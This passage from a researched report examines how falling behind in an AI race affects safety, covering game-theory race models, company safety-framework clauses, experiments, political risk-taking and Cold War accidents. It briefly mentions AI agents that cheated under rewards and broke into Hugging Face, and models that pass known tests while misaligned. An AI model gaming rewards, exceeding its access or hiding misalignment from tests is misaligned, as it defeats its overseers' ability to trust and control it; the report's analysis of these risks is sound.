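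States under pressure to catch up seem more likely to deploy anyway, which favours sharing. The choice of method also matters, because a fix gives a developer a reason to go ahead, whereas a test that exposes hidden misalignment can give it a reason to wait. Tests of a model's tendencies are also less useful for improving its capabilities than tests of those capabilities. Leading companies could therefore start by sharing the questions and neuron comparisons that reveal emergent misalignment, many of which are already public, and translating them into Russian and Persian. The main danger would be false confidence, because a model can pass a known test and still be misaligned.

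## What do formal models say about the side that is behind in a race?

Being behind makes a competitor more dangerous in some formal models and harmless in others. The result depends mostly on whether that competitor can still win and whether its own system can cause a disaster. In one of the oldest models, the competitor that is behind never has an accident itself but pushes the leader into having one.

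These models come from game theory. Each player does whatever is best for itself given what the others do, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player would do better by changing only its own. The results help to show what other conditions must hold before pressure to catch up makes a state careless. They are not estimates of the real risk, because modellers choose most of the numbers themselves.

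### How a pursuer endangers the leader

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its level of safety s is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

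A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI works safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad a team considers a rival's victory to be. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's ability, and the leader's ability is higher by D.

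1. If the leader wins with safety s, the pursuer gets 1 − e with probability s. Its expected payoff is (1 − e)s.
2. If the pursuer wins instead, its expected payoff equals its own safety level. It is therefore willing to cut its safety to (1 − e)s in order to win, but no further.
3. To stay ahead of a pursuer that does this, the leader can be safer than the pursuer by at most D. So s − (1 − e)s ≤ D, which simplifies to es ≤ D.
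4. The most safety the leader can afford is therefore s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the leader. They don't give the pursuer's safety level, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a special case of a more general model, and it is indeed 1 − e times the leader's.

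| Ability gap D | Enmity e | Leader's safety | Pursuer's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |

In the first row, the pursuer is willing to drop every precaution but never builds anything. The leader builds the AI and has an 80% chance of disaster. Without a pursuer, the leader could take every precaution and still win, so the pursuer creates all of the danger even though the disaster happens at the leader. Counting the risk against whoever trained the system assigns all of it to the leader without explaining why the leader was careless.

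Rules that bind only the leader can shift the risk to the trailing developer. Suppose a regulator makes the leader take every precaution, so that s = 1, and D is 0.2. The pursuer can now win with any safety level below 0.8. In the first two rows it would choose a level just below 0.8, and the chance of disaster would be about 20%. That is much lower than 60% or 80%, but the disaster would now happen at the trailing developer.

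With more than two teams, the leader's safety depends only on its gap to the team in second place. The leading US companies are mostly closer to one another than to any developer in Russia or Iran. In this model, then, a Russian developer a year behind would not make Anthropic or OpenAI any less careful, since each already has a closer rival.

The result changes if each team knows only its own ability. With two teams and e = 1, each chooses a safety level equal to half its ability, so a team with an ability of 0.8 chooses 0.4 and one with 0.2 chooses 0.1. The weaker team is more careless, but this does no harm because the stronger team always wins.

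Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest-scoring team always wins and that only the winner's safety matters, so a trailing team can't cause a disaster in their model. The model is therefore no evidence that trailing developers are harmless.

### What if the weaker side can get lucky?

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the same payoffs but add luck. If k is a state's ability minus its safety, its chance of winning is:

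P(state 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. If the leader's score is 0.2 higher, the laggard still wins 27% of the time when m is 5 and 12% of the time when m is 10. If the laggard wins, its own safety level determines the chance of disaster.

Luck sometimes lets the careless side win such a race, but it also makes cutting corners less rewarding, because a small gain in speed no longer guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect usually dominates, so races are usually more dangerous when luck matters less. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 paper that models whether countries would accept a moratorium on superintelligence, similarly suggests that knowing exactly what it takes to win might encourage a confident frontrunner to race.

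States that learn they are far apart in ability compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about rivals generally adds to the danger, with exceptions when enmity is low. When the model includes luck, public knowledge of everyone's ability is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. In one simulation with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge became riskier once m, which measures decisiveness, rose above about 6.

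A trailing state can use published benchmarks to estimate roughly how far it is behind the leaders' released models, but not how far it is behind their internal ones. If it is far behind, better information about the gap might lead it to give up. China is close enough that the same information could make its race with the United States more dangerous.

The part of this work most relevant to trailing developers drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster:

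Overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety

At γ = 1 only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, and at γ = 0.5 both sides' precautions count equally. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions count for more, partly because the loser is usually the weaker side, which takes fewer precautions. Each side also gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so both take fewer. In the simplest case, where neither side knows even its own ability, moving from γ = 1 to γ = 0.5 with enmity of 0.9 cuts both sides' safety to 55% of its former level, unless it was already at the maximum. A trailing developer that can cause an accident of its own therefore makes the leader less careful too.

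Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that autocracies care less about disasters than democracies do. In their model, a democracy therefore takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. They base the assumption on evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war, but this difference may not carry over to AI.

### When the side that is behind can deploy early

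In these models each side makes a single choice and the race ends. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, instead examine when a state will deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. A lagging state that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, holds back unless it catches up with the leader. A very hostile lagging state that is closer to the leader deploys the technology before making it safer, to try to gain an advantage. If that state catches up, the shared risk falls.

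A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Keep the earlier payoffs, and suppose that one side or the other will eventually succeed safely if the laggard waits. Deploying early raises the laggard's chance of winning but carries a 20% chance of disaster. It is worth doing if:

extra chance of winning × e > chance of disaster × (1 − e)

The left side is what the laggard gains, because winning is worth e more to it than losing. The right side is what it gives up, because a disaster destroys an outcome worth at least 1 − e to it.

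| Laggard's position | Enmity | Extra chance of winning | Gain | Loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 0.7 | 5 points | 0.035 | 0.06 | Waits |
| Close behind | 0.7 | 30 points | 0.21 | 0.06 | Deploys early |
| Close behind | 0.3 | 30 points | 0.09 | 0.14 | Waits |
| Level | 0.7 | 5 points | 0.035 | 0.06 | Waits |

A state far behind would probably lose even if it rushed, so it gains little by taking the risk. A state that has drawn level has about an even chance and doesn't need to rush. The state in between has the most to gain from rushing, and the 20% risk would disappear if it caught up.

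This contradicts Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a bigger gap never makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because the laggard in their model can only threaten to win, and a big enough lead removes that threat. A laggard that can deploy at any time has a real chance of success and of causing a disaster, whatever the leader does.

The isolated states are hard to assign to a row. North Korea is hostile but probably too far behind to gain much by rushing. Russia is perhaps a year behind and could be in either of the first two rows, depending more on whether its leaders believe they can catch up than on the true size of the gap.

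### Why safer technology can increase the risk

Stafford and colleagues also describe risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more boldly. If competitors are not yet using the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may reduce the risk less than expected, or even increase it.

The inequality above can produce both results. A state with enmity of 0.5 that could raise its chance of winning by 10 points deploys early only if the chance of disaster is below 10%. At 20% it waits, so the risk from early deployment is zero. If safety research lowers the chance of disaster to 8%, the state deploys and the risk rises to 8%. With enmity of 0.9, the same state would already have deployed at 20%, so the same research would reduce the risk from 20% to 8%.

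This can make a bitter enemy a better candidate for shared safety research than a mild rival, because the enemy is more likely to be using dangerous systems already. But risk compensation happens only if a state knows how dangerous its system is. A developer that never tests for misalignment may think the chance of disaster is 1% when it is 20%, and would deploy with or without the research.

### The models of 2026

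In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady pace. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and the risk generally grows with the gap. The less capable firm adds no risk.

In the cooperative equilibrium, the firm that is behind always develops at full speed. The leader may pause until its rival or safety knowledge catches up, and eventually both firms advance no faster than safety knowledge does. If the risk is low, firms race instead, but racing is no longer an equilibrium once the risk is high enough. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria, so two firms may race only because each expects the other to.

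Even a small loss from slowing down can be enough to make the leader race. In one example from this middle range, a leader whose rival never slows down earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races and 0.3396, or about 1.5% less, if it slows down, so it races.

Restraint is harder to sustain in the middle range if firms see each other's progress only after a delay, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Frontier companies create such a delay when they use unreleased models internally, and a security service might never reveal what it has.

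The same economists' *Racing to Ruin*, also from 2026, explains why the follower's technology might add no risk. In its model, a disaster happens when technology crosses some unknown level, and only the leader explores new levels. If the leader has reached a level safely, its rival can follow safely. But if each firm thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, neither stops, and disaster is certain. A secretive rival could therefore frighten the leader into racing without doing anything dangerous itself.

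*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. With more firms, the industry puts more of its resources into speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well try to win. A trailing state could reason the same way.

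*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical labs, each of which can cause a catastrophe that ruins all of them. The model covers the period from the automation of AI programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Both numbers are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the labs instead followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

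If only one lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%. This would lower the chance of catastrophe to 57%, achieving only 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will slow down when one firm credibly commits to doing so. In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize for winning. If the prize is small compared with what each lab has anyway, a little restraint by one lab can make the others speed up.

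The labs in Gan's model also show risk compensation. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old pace. They speed up, so it falls only to 66%. The speedup cancels about a quarter of the gain but does not reverse it, because these labs were already racing.

In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real releases are delayed and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals, which the model omits. The result therefore doesn't settle whether publishing weights makes trailing states safer.

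Being behind can also make a developer more patient. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (*AI Safety and Competition*, 2026) find that firms may rush to deploy when going first brings a big advantage, but may otherwise wait and learn from their rivals' experiments. A trailing developer that wants a useful system and doesn't expect to gain from being early has good reason to let the leaders deploy first and learn from their mistakes.

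### Which assumptions matter most?

| Model | Whose system can cause the disaster? | How can the side behind win? | What being behind does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's | It can't if abilities are public | Endangers the leader |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The winner's, or both | By luck | Usually means fewer precautions |
| Stafford and colleagues | That of whoever deploys | By deploying early | Leads to waiting or gambling |
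| Fudenberg and Koh | The leader's | By catching up | Adds no risk directly |
| Gan | Every lab's | By arriving early enough | Not modelled, since labs start level |

The most important assumption in these models is whose system can cause the disaster. If only the winner's or leader's system can, the modeller has already assumed that the risk is confined to that developer. Such a model can explain why a leader takes risks, but it can't show that trailing developers are safe.

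*Racing to Ruin* offers the best defence of this assumption, which is that a level of technology that is safe for one firm is safe for the next. That might be true of a hazard in the technology itself, but it is less plausible for misalignment, which depends on how each developer trains and tests its model. Rewards that encouraged cheating and a test environment that leaked were part of the reason OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If a leader had used a model of similar ability safely, that would be weak evidence that a ministry with different training data and weaker monitoring could do the same. The assumption that every developer adds its own risk therefore seems closer to the truth.

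The other doubtful assumption is that only the first developer to succeed wins a big prize. Iran may want an AI platform that works in Persian without foreign suppliers, which would be useful even if other countries built theirs first. If so, its developers are not in the kind of race these models describe. They might still be careless because they lack money, staff or interest in safety, but reducing enmity would not change that. The models fit best where a state believes that a rival's lead in AI threatens its survival.

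### When a rival's weak safeguards justify weaker ones

Some companies' safety policies contain a practical counterpart to these models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 considered competitors' models when judging how much risk their own would add. These were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company might therefore weaken its safeguards if a competitor had released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

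The clauses differed a good deal:

- **Anthropic** might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then press for US regulation. Its 2023 policy had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency".
- **OpenAI** could adjust its safeguards if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the other developer.
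- **Google DeepMind** said in February 2025 that adopting its protocols might depend on whether others did. It removed that line in September, but could still relax security for a model no more capable than less secure public ones.
- **Meta** tied its thresholds to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat.

Microsoft and Amazon only implied such comparisons, by measuring what a model adds to tools that are already available.

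Anthropic and OpenAI argued that strict safeguards achieve less when a competitor lacks them. This makes some sense for misuse, because a criminal needs only one model. If anyone can download an equally capable model that refuses nothing, other models' refusals protect fewer people. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's dangerous tasks, is the sort of model that could trigger such a clause. But it could do so only for leading models of similar ability, and the leaders' newest models are usually some months ahead.

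The argument fails for loss of control, because every careless developer adds to the chance of an accident. Suppose a leader has a 1% chance of losing control of its system and a trailing developer has a 5% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 5.95%. If the leader lowers its safety standard to match the trailing developer's, that chance rises to 9.75%.

Williams and colleagues also object that a company often can't tell how capable a rival's model is or which safeguards it has, and that the company has a reason to err in its own favour. They add that some harms grow with the number of people using a badly protected model. In their view, one defector could lead many companies to lower their standards at once, or standards could slip gradually, with each increase in risk looking acceptable. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor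 only weakly limits this decline if the competitor has almost no safeguards.

These clauses can therefore produce the same pattern as the two-team model, in which a trailing developer makes the leader less safe. The mechanism is different, because the leader only has to conclude that its own precautions no longer make much difference, whether or not it fears losing. Companies could avoid the problem by applying such clauses to misuse but not to loss of control.

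## Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

People sometimes take more risks when they fall behind, mostly when they are close enough to catch up. The evidence that this happens in an AI race is weak. A 2026 experiment found that being behind affected risk-taking in some analyses but not others. Studies of politicians are also mixed. Heads of government who are likely to lose office start fewer international crises than secure ones.

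### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to play a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately:

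| Player's choice | Pay if the rival chooses Safe | Pay if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe choices could then cost the winner everything:

Winner's chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe

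A setback wiped out all the player's earnings from the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 units each in the 10% group, but only 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and still chose it 56% of the time in each of the other two.

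Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. Players facing a 90% maximum risk played no more safely than those facing 60%, and a person's taste for risk in a separate gambling task did not predict Unsafe choices. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often, so people didn't ignore the risk altogether.

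The findings about falling behind come from exploratory tests, which the researchers had not planned in advance, on 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In the most detailed version, each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% if both players had just chosen Safe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). When the researchers left out each player's first-round choice, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant (−0.238, p = 0.113). The effect could easily be chance, since it only just passes the usual threshold of 0.05 in one version and fails in the other.

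The effect also depended on what the player had just done. Adding up the coefficients from the most detailed version gives these estimates:

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Effect of each step ahead on the odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −7% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were if anything more likely to choose it again. In simpler versions of the analysis that don't separate players by their previous choice, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe choices, though not significantly. The paper's title claims more than these results support.

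The rival's last move predicted risk-taking better than falling behind did. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 84% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (0.607, p = 0.002). A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time after an Unsafe move by the rival, compared with about 57% after falling one step behind. Even this result was weaker in the preregistered type of regression (0.282, p = 0.057).

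It is also hard to tell whether players who chose Unsafe when behind were trying to catch up or copying their rivals. A player's position depended only on how often each side had chosen Unsafe, so a player was behind exactly when the rival had chosen it more often. For the same reason, winners chose Unsafe more often on average than losers. Players who habitually chose Unsafe therefore tended to be ahead. In the simpler comparisons, this could hide a real effect of falling behind, and the experiment doesn't rule one out.

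### A private risk and a shared one

Losers in this game could not suffer a setback. A player too far behind to win could therefore choose Unsafe for the extra pay without risking anything, so the rules gave trailing players a reason to be careless. In the 90% group, losing could even earn a player more than winning. If one player always chose Unsafe and the other did so from the second round on, the winner could expect about 12 units and the loser about 17.

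An AI catastrophe would harm the losing side no matter which side caused it. This might make people more careful than the players were, because losing would not protect them. It might also make them less careful, because most of the harm would fall on others. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their design leaves out harm to others, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

### Where in the ranking do people gamble most?

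Sport provides better evidence about how position affects risk-taking, because the stakes are higher and the contestants are professionals. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each lifter gets six attempts and announces the weight before each one. Only successful lifts count, so announcing a heavier weight is a bigger gamble. Because rankings change during a competition, the researchers could compare the same lifter in different positions on the same day.

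Lifters took more risk as they dropped from first to sixth place, announcing heavier weights, and less risk as they dropped further. Around 11th to 17th place, depending on the method, they took no more risk than when leading. In sixth place, a lifter announced about 1.8 kilograms more than in first, half the usual increase between attempts. With simpler methods, the estimated difference was about 0.9 kilograms.

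The lifters seem to have responded to what they could gain. Risk-taking jumped between third place, which earns a medal, and fourth, which doesn't. Lifters also announced 1.2 kilograms more when the rival just ahead was close and the one behind was far away, and 1.2 kilograms less when the reverse was true.

These gambles were modest. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the sixth-placed lifter's extra 1.8 kilograms lowered it by about two points. Still, the pattern resembles the prediction by Stafford and colleagues that a hostile state close to the leader will gamble while one far behind will wait. If the pattern carries over to AI, China has more reason to gamble than North Korea. But a weightlifting ranking can't be converted into months of capability lag.

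A lifter was also at least 10% more likely to succeed at the same weight when ranked sixth than when ranked first. Genakos and Pagliero think psychological pressure is the most likely reason, since tiredness didn't explain the difference. They report similar results for professional divers. Leaders under pressure may therefore take fewer risks but make more mistakes.

*Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* found no support for the theoretical prediction that trailing teams would take more risks because they had nothing to lose. The paper studied professional teams that started the second stage of a contest either ahead or behind.

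### Prospect theory

Prospect theory offers a psychological reason why a state that is behind might gamble. *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making* (Vieider and Vis, 2019) explains that, under this theory, people judge an outcome by how it differs from a reference point, not by its absolute level. People tend to avoid risks when choosing between gains and seek them when choosing between losses.

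As a simplified example, suppose the pain of a loss equals the square root of its size, so that losing twice as much hurts less than twice as badly. A certain loss of 50 then causes pain of √50, or about 7.1. An even chance of losing 100 or nothing causes expected pain of ½ × √100, or 5. The average loss is the same, but the gamble hurts less, so the person prefers it. If the pleasure of a gain also equals the square root of its size, the same person prefers a certain gain of 50 to an even chance of gaining 100 or nothing.

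In the best-known test, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. With the first, 400 people would certainly die. With the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Most people chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, but the certain option when the same outcomes were described as lives saved.

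Politicians show similar biases, although some studies find them weaker. *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (Linde and Vis, 2017) found that Dutch members of parliament departed from strictly rational choice in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. *How politicians make decisions under risk* found that politicians were less inclined than students to gamble when facing losses. *In a League of Their Own*, however, found that Dutch local politicians and students mostly decided alike. An experiment described in Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers* (2014) also found that politicians had the same basic weaknesses as everyone else. These results give little reason to think that political experience removes the bias, though Dutch legislators may be a poor guide to the rulers of Iran or North Korea.

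The greater difficulty is that nobody knows which reference point a government uses. Chinese officials may see a six-month lag behind the best American models as a loss, or they may compare it with the longer lags of earlier years and see a gain worth protecting. The theory predicts gambling in the first case and caution in the second, so almost any behaviour can fit it afterwards. Linde and Vis found that votes mattered more than policy to politicians' reference points, so a leader might feel little loss from being behind in AI unless it threatened their hold on power.

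### Gambling for resurrection

The theory of gambling for resurrection begins with that threat. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analyses it formally for leaders deciding whether to intervene abroad. A leader who expects to lose office soon has little to lose from a failed war, but could keep power by winning one. Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity*, describe such a leader's punishment as "truncated".

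The same reasoning could apply to a rushed AI project. Suppose a leader cares only about staying in office and has a 10% chance of doing so by waiting. If they rush the project, there is a 30% chance that it succeeds and keeps them in office, and a 70% chance that it fails and they lose office. This leader would rush, but would wait if waiting gave them an 80% chance of staying in office. In both cases, they ignore how much damage a failure would do to the country. The reasoning no longer holds if a failure could kill the leader or harm them much more than losing office would, because losing office is then not the worst outcome they face.

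Evidence from international crises goes against the theory that leaders take more risks when they are likely to lose office. Chiozza and Goemans tested it on 1,364 leaders who held office between 1919 and 1992. Leaders with a low risk of losing office were about three times as likely to start an international crisis as those with a high risk. Compared with staying at peace, winning or drawing a crisis roughly halved a leader's chance of losing office, and losing one made it no worse overall. Insecure leaders therefore seemed to have something to gain from a gamble, as the theory assumes, but they were less likely to take it. One explanation is that losing is less dangerous for secure leaders.

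Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder's *War and the Reelection Motive* (2013) studied 48 democracies with term limits and found that leaders in their final term were more likely to start conflicts than those who could still run again. This fits the narrower idea that leaders take more risks when voters can no longer punish them. It isn't gambling for resurrection, because victory could not win these leaders another term.

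An insecure leader who avoids starting a crisis might still neglect AI safety, because everyone can see a crisis, while a government can skip a safety test in secret. But a leader who expects to lose power within a year gains little from an AI project that takes three years. Insecurity might therefore make leaders rush to deploy an existing system, such as a downloaded model, more often than it makes them start a long race to build a better one.

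### Do governments behave like individuals?

Governments make many important decisions in groups, but this may not correct an individual's bias. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) examined how biases that favour conflict, including the tendency to gamble to avoid losses, operate in small groups. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, says in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that groups may be as likely as individuals to make foreign policy more hawkish. Joshua Kertzer suggested that Vladimir Putin might take greater military risks because the invasion of Ukraine had gone worse than he expected, and that discussing it with advisers would be unlikely to stop him.

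Groups that fall behind may not all make the same choice. *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) argues that the balance of foreign policy experience between a leader and their advisers affects the risks they take in war. The AI equivalent would be technical experience. A head of state who can't judge whether a system is safe depends on advisers, some of whom may have promised results by a certain date.

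Many decisions that affect safety never reach a head of state. Engineers decide which tests to run, and at OpenAI, on-call staff let a hacking test continue after an alert. The director of a state laboratory that faces closure may have a stronger reason to take risks than the president, even if the country isn't far behind. Studies of national leaders wouldn't capture that pressure.

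## Did the trailing side cut safety in Cold War technology races?

The Soviet Union repeatedly cut safety in technologies where it trailed the United States, and some of the accidents that followed were terrible. But the United States also took grave risks while it was ahead. In 1961, when the United States was slightly behind in crewed spaceflight, NASA delayed its first crewed flight to run another test. Being behind probably made some of the Soviet accidents more likely, but secrecy and how easily a doubter could stop the work seem to have mattered at least as much.

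### Plutonium at Mayak

Mayak, in the southern Urals, was the first Soviet plant to make plutonium for bombs. Its first reactor started up in June 1948, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders wanted a bomb as soon as possible. The historian Kate Brown writes that the plant's managers, who had little money, saved on training, buildings, worker safety and radiation monitoring. Security officials made workers memorise complicated blueprints and procedures but hid from them how harmful the materials were. Because of this secrecy, many people who might have objected to the danger didn't know about it.

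After the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949, the government demanded more bombs in less time, according to the Environment & Society Portal, which reports that 17,245 workers received excessive doses of radiation between 1948 and 1958. From 1949 to 1952 the plant also dumped radioactive waste into the Techa river, and people in villages downstream developed radiation sickness. *Mayak, Russia*, a campaign group's account, dates the releases to 1949 through 1956 and puts them at 100 petabecquerels, or 100 quadrillion radioactive decays a second.

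Estimates of the deaths differ enormously. Brown calls Mayak a catastrophe deadlier than an attack like the one on Hiroshima. Epidemiologists who followed about 30,000 people from the river villages attributed fewer than a hundred cancer deaths to the radiation by the end of the 1990s. Brown's comparison looks too strong, even though the epidemiologists' count leaves out the plant's workers. It would require tens of thousands of deaths, which is more than the number of workers who received excessive doses.

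Being behind made the work less risky in one respect. David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet physicists had ideas for a better bomb but first copied the American plutonium design, which spies had supplied, because the Americans had already shown that it worked.

### The submarine K-19

The Soviet navy commissioned the K-19, its first nuclear submarine with ballistic missiles, in November 1960, the same month the first American Polaris submarine went on patrol. *The Widowmaker*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency's Cryptologic Almanac, describes the Soviet side as behind in both the number and quality of its strategic weapons. 19FortyFive, a popular defence site, reports that the builders rushed the K-19, that it broke down repeatedly in sea trials, and that its captain, Nikolai Zateyev, thought it unfit for combat. In February 1961 one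 of its reactors lost pressure and nobody could explain why, but the navy still sent the submarine to a large exercise that June.

On July 4 a pipe in a reactor's cooling system burst. Shutting down a reactor isn't enough in such a case, because the radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, at first 6–7% of the earlier power and still about 0.5% a day later (Ølgaard 1996, *Accidents in Nuclear Ships*). A reactor that had been running at 35 megawatts would produce more than 2 megawatts just after shutdown, which can melt the fuel if no water is cooling it.

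According to *Beyond Chernobyl*, a short report in a military health journal, the K-19 had no backup cooling system. Crew members had to weld one inside the contaminated reactor compartment. It worked, but eight of them died within days. Sources that count 22 deaths include 14 men who died over the next two years, while the Cryptologic Almanac counts eight dead and about two dozen injured.

Other Soviet nuclear ships had accidents too. Ølgaard found credible reports of 35 accidents and lesser incidents on Soviet or Russian nuclear ships, compared with five on American ones and one on a French one. As far as he knew, no Western nuclear ship had lost its reactor coolant. He warns that some of his information may be wrong because navies hide accidents. The Soviet Union also built more nuclear submarines than the United States, but far fewer than seven times as many.

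### The R-16 rocket

In 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted at the United Nations that his country was producing strategic rockets "like sausages from a machine". *Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000) explains that this was untrue of intercontinental missiles. The existing missile, the R-7, had been a relative failure as a weapon, and Soviet leaders needed the new R-16 to back up the boast.

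The deadline for the R-16's first launch seems to have been largely ceremonial. Amusing Planet's *Nedelin Catastrophe* (2023) says that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who led the programme, and the designer Mikhail Yangel wanted a successful launch before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on November 7, as a gift to Khrushchev. Today I Found Out's *Catastrophe* adds that the project was several months ahead of its official schedule. If these popular accounts are right, Nedelin was rushing to please his superiors and could have waited without missing a government deadline.

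Propellant began leaking from the rocket on October 23. The commission, which Nedelin chaired, postponed the launch by a day and ordered engineers to make the repairs with the tanks full. Thirty minutes before the new launch time, about 200 people were still near the pad. When someone suggested that Nedelin leave, he asked what there was to be afraid of. Then a fault in the control system started the second-stage engine, which set fire to the propellant in the first stage below it. The control system had no circuit to block stray commands.

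Siddiqi puts the death toll at 126, including Nedelin, and notes that other counts range from 92 to 165. An article in The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150. Yangel survived because he had gone into a bunker to smoke.

The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the Soviet press did not report what really happened until 1989, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* reports that officials told the victims' families to keep quiet. It adds that they blamed nobody because, they said, the surviving engineers had suffered enough.

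The accident also slowed the Soviet Union in the space race. Nedelin had chaired the commission for Vostok, the first crewed Soviet spacecraft, and several organisations worked on both projects. Active work on Vostok did not resume for more than two weeks, and the crewed launch planned for December became impossible.

### Soyuz 1

By early 1967 the Soviet Union had lost its lead in space. It had flown no cosmonauts for two years, while NASA had flown ten Gemini missions and practised docking in orbit. *Fifty years later* in The Space Review, Siddiqi's reconstruction of the Soyuz 1 flight from transcripts and memoirs, describes three attempts to test the new Soyuz spacecraft without a crew. One spacecraft failed to point itself correctly for its return and was lost, another attempt ended in an explosion that wrecked the launch pad, and searchers recovered the third spacecraft, which had a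 hole in its heat shield, from the bottom of a lake.

Officials skipped the obvious next step, another test. They planned to launch one cosmonaut and then three more the next day, dock the two spacecraft, and have two cosmonauts climb from one to the other. May Day was approaching, and the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution fell in the same year. According to Air & Space Magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight*, some Russian authors also claim that Dmitry Ustinov, the party official who oversaw the rocket industry, wanted a flight before a summit of communist parties at Karlovy Vary.

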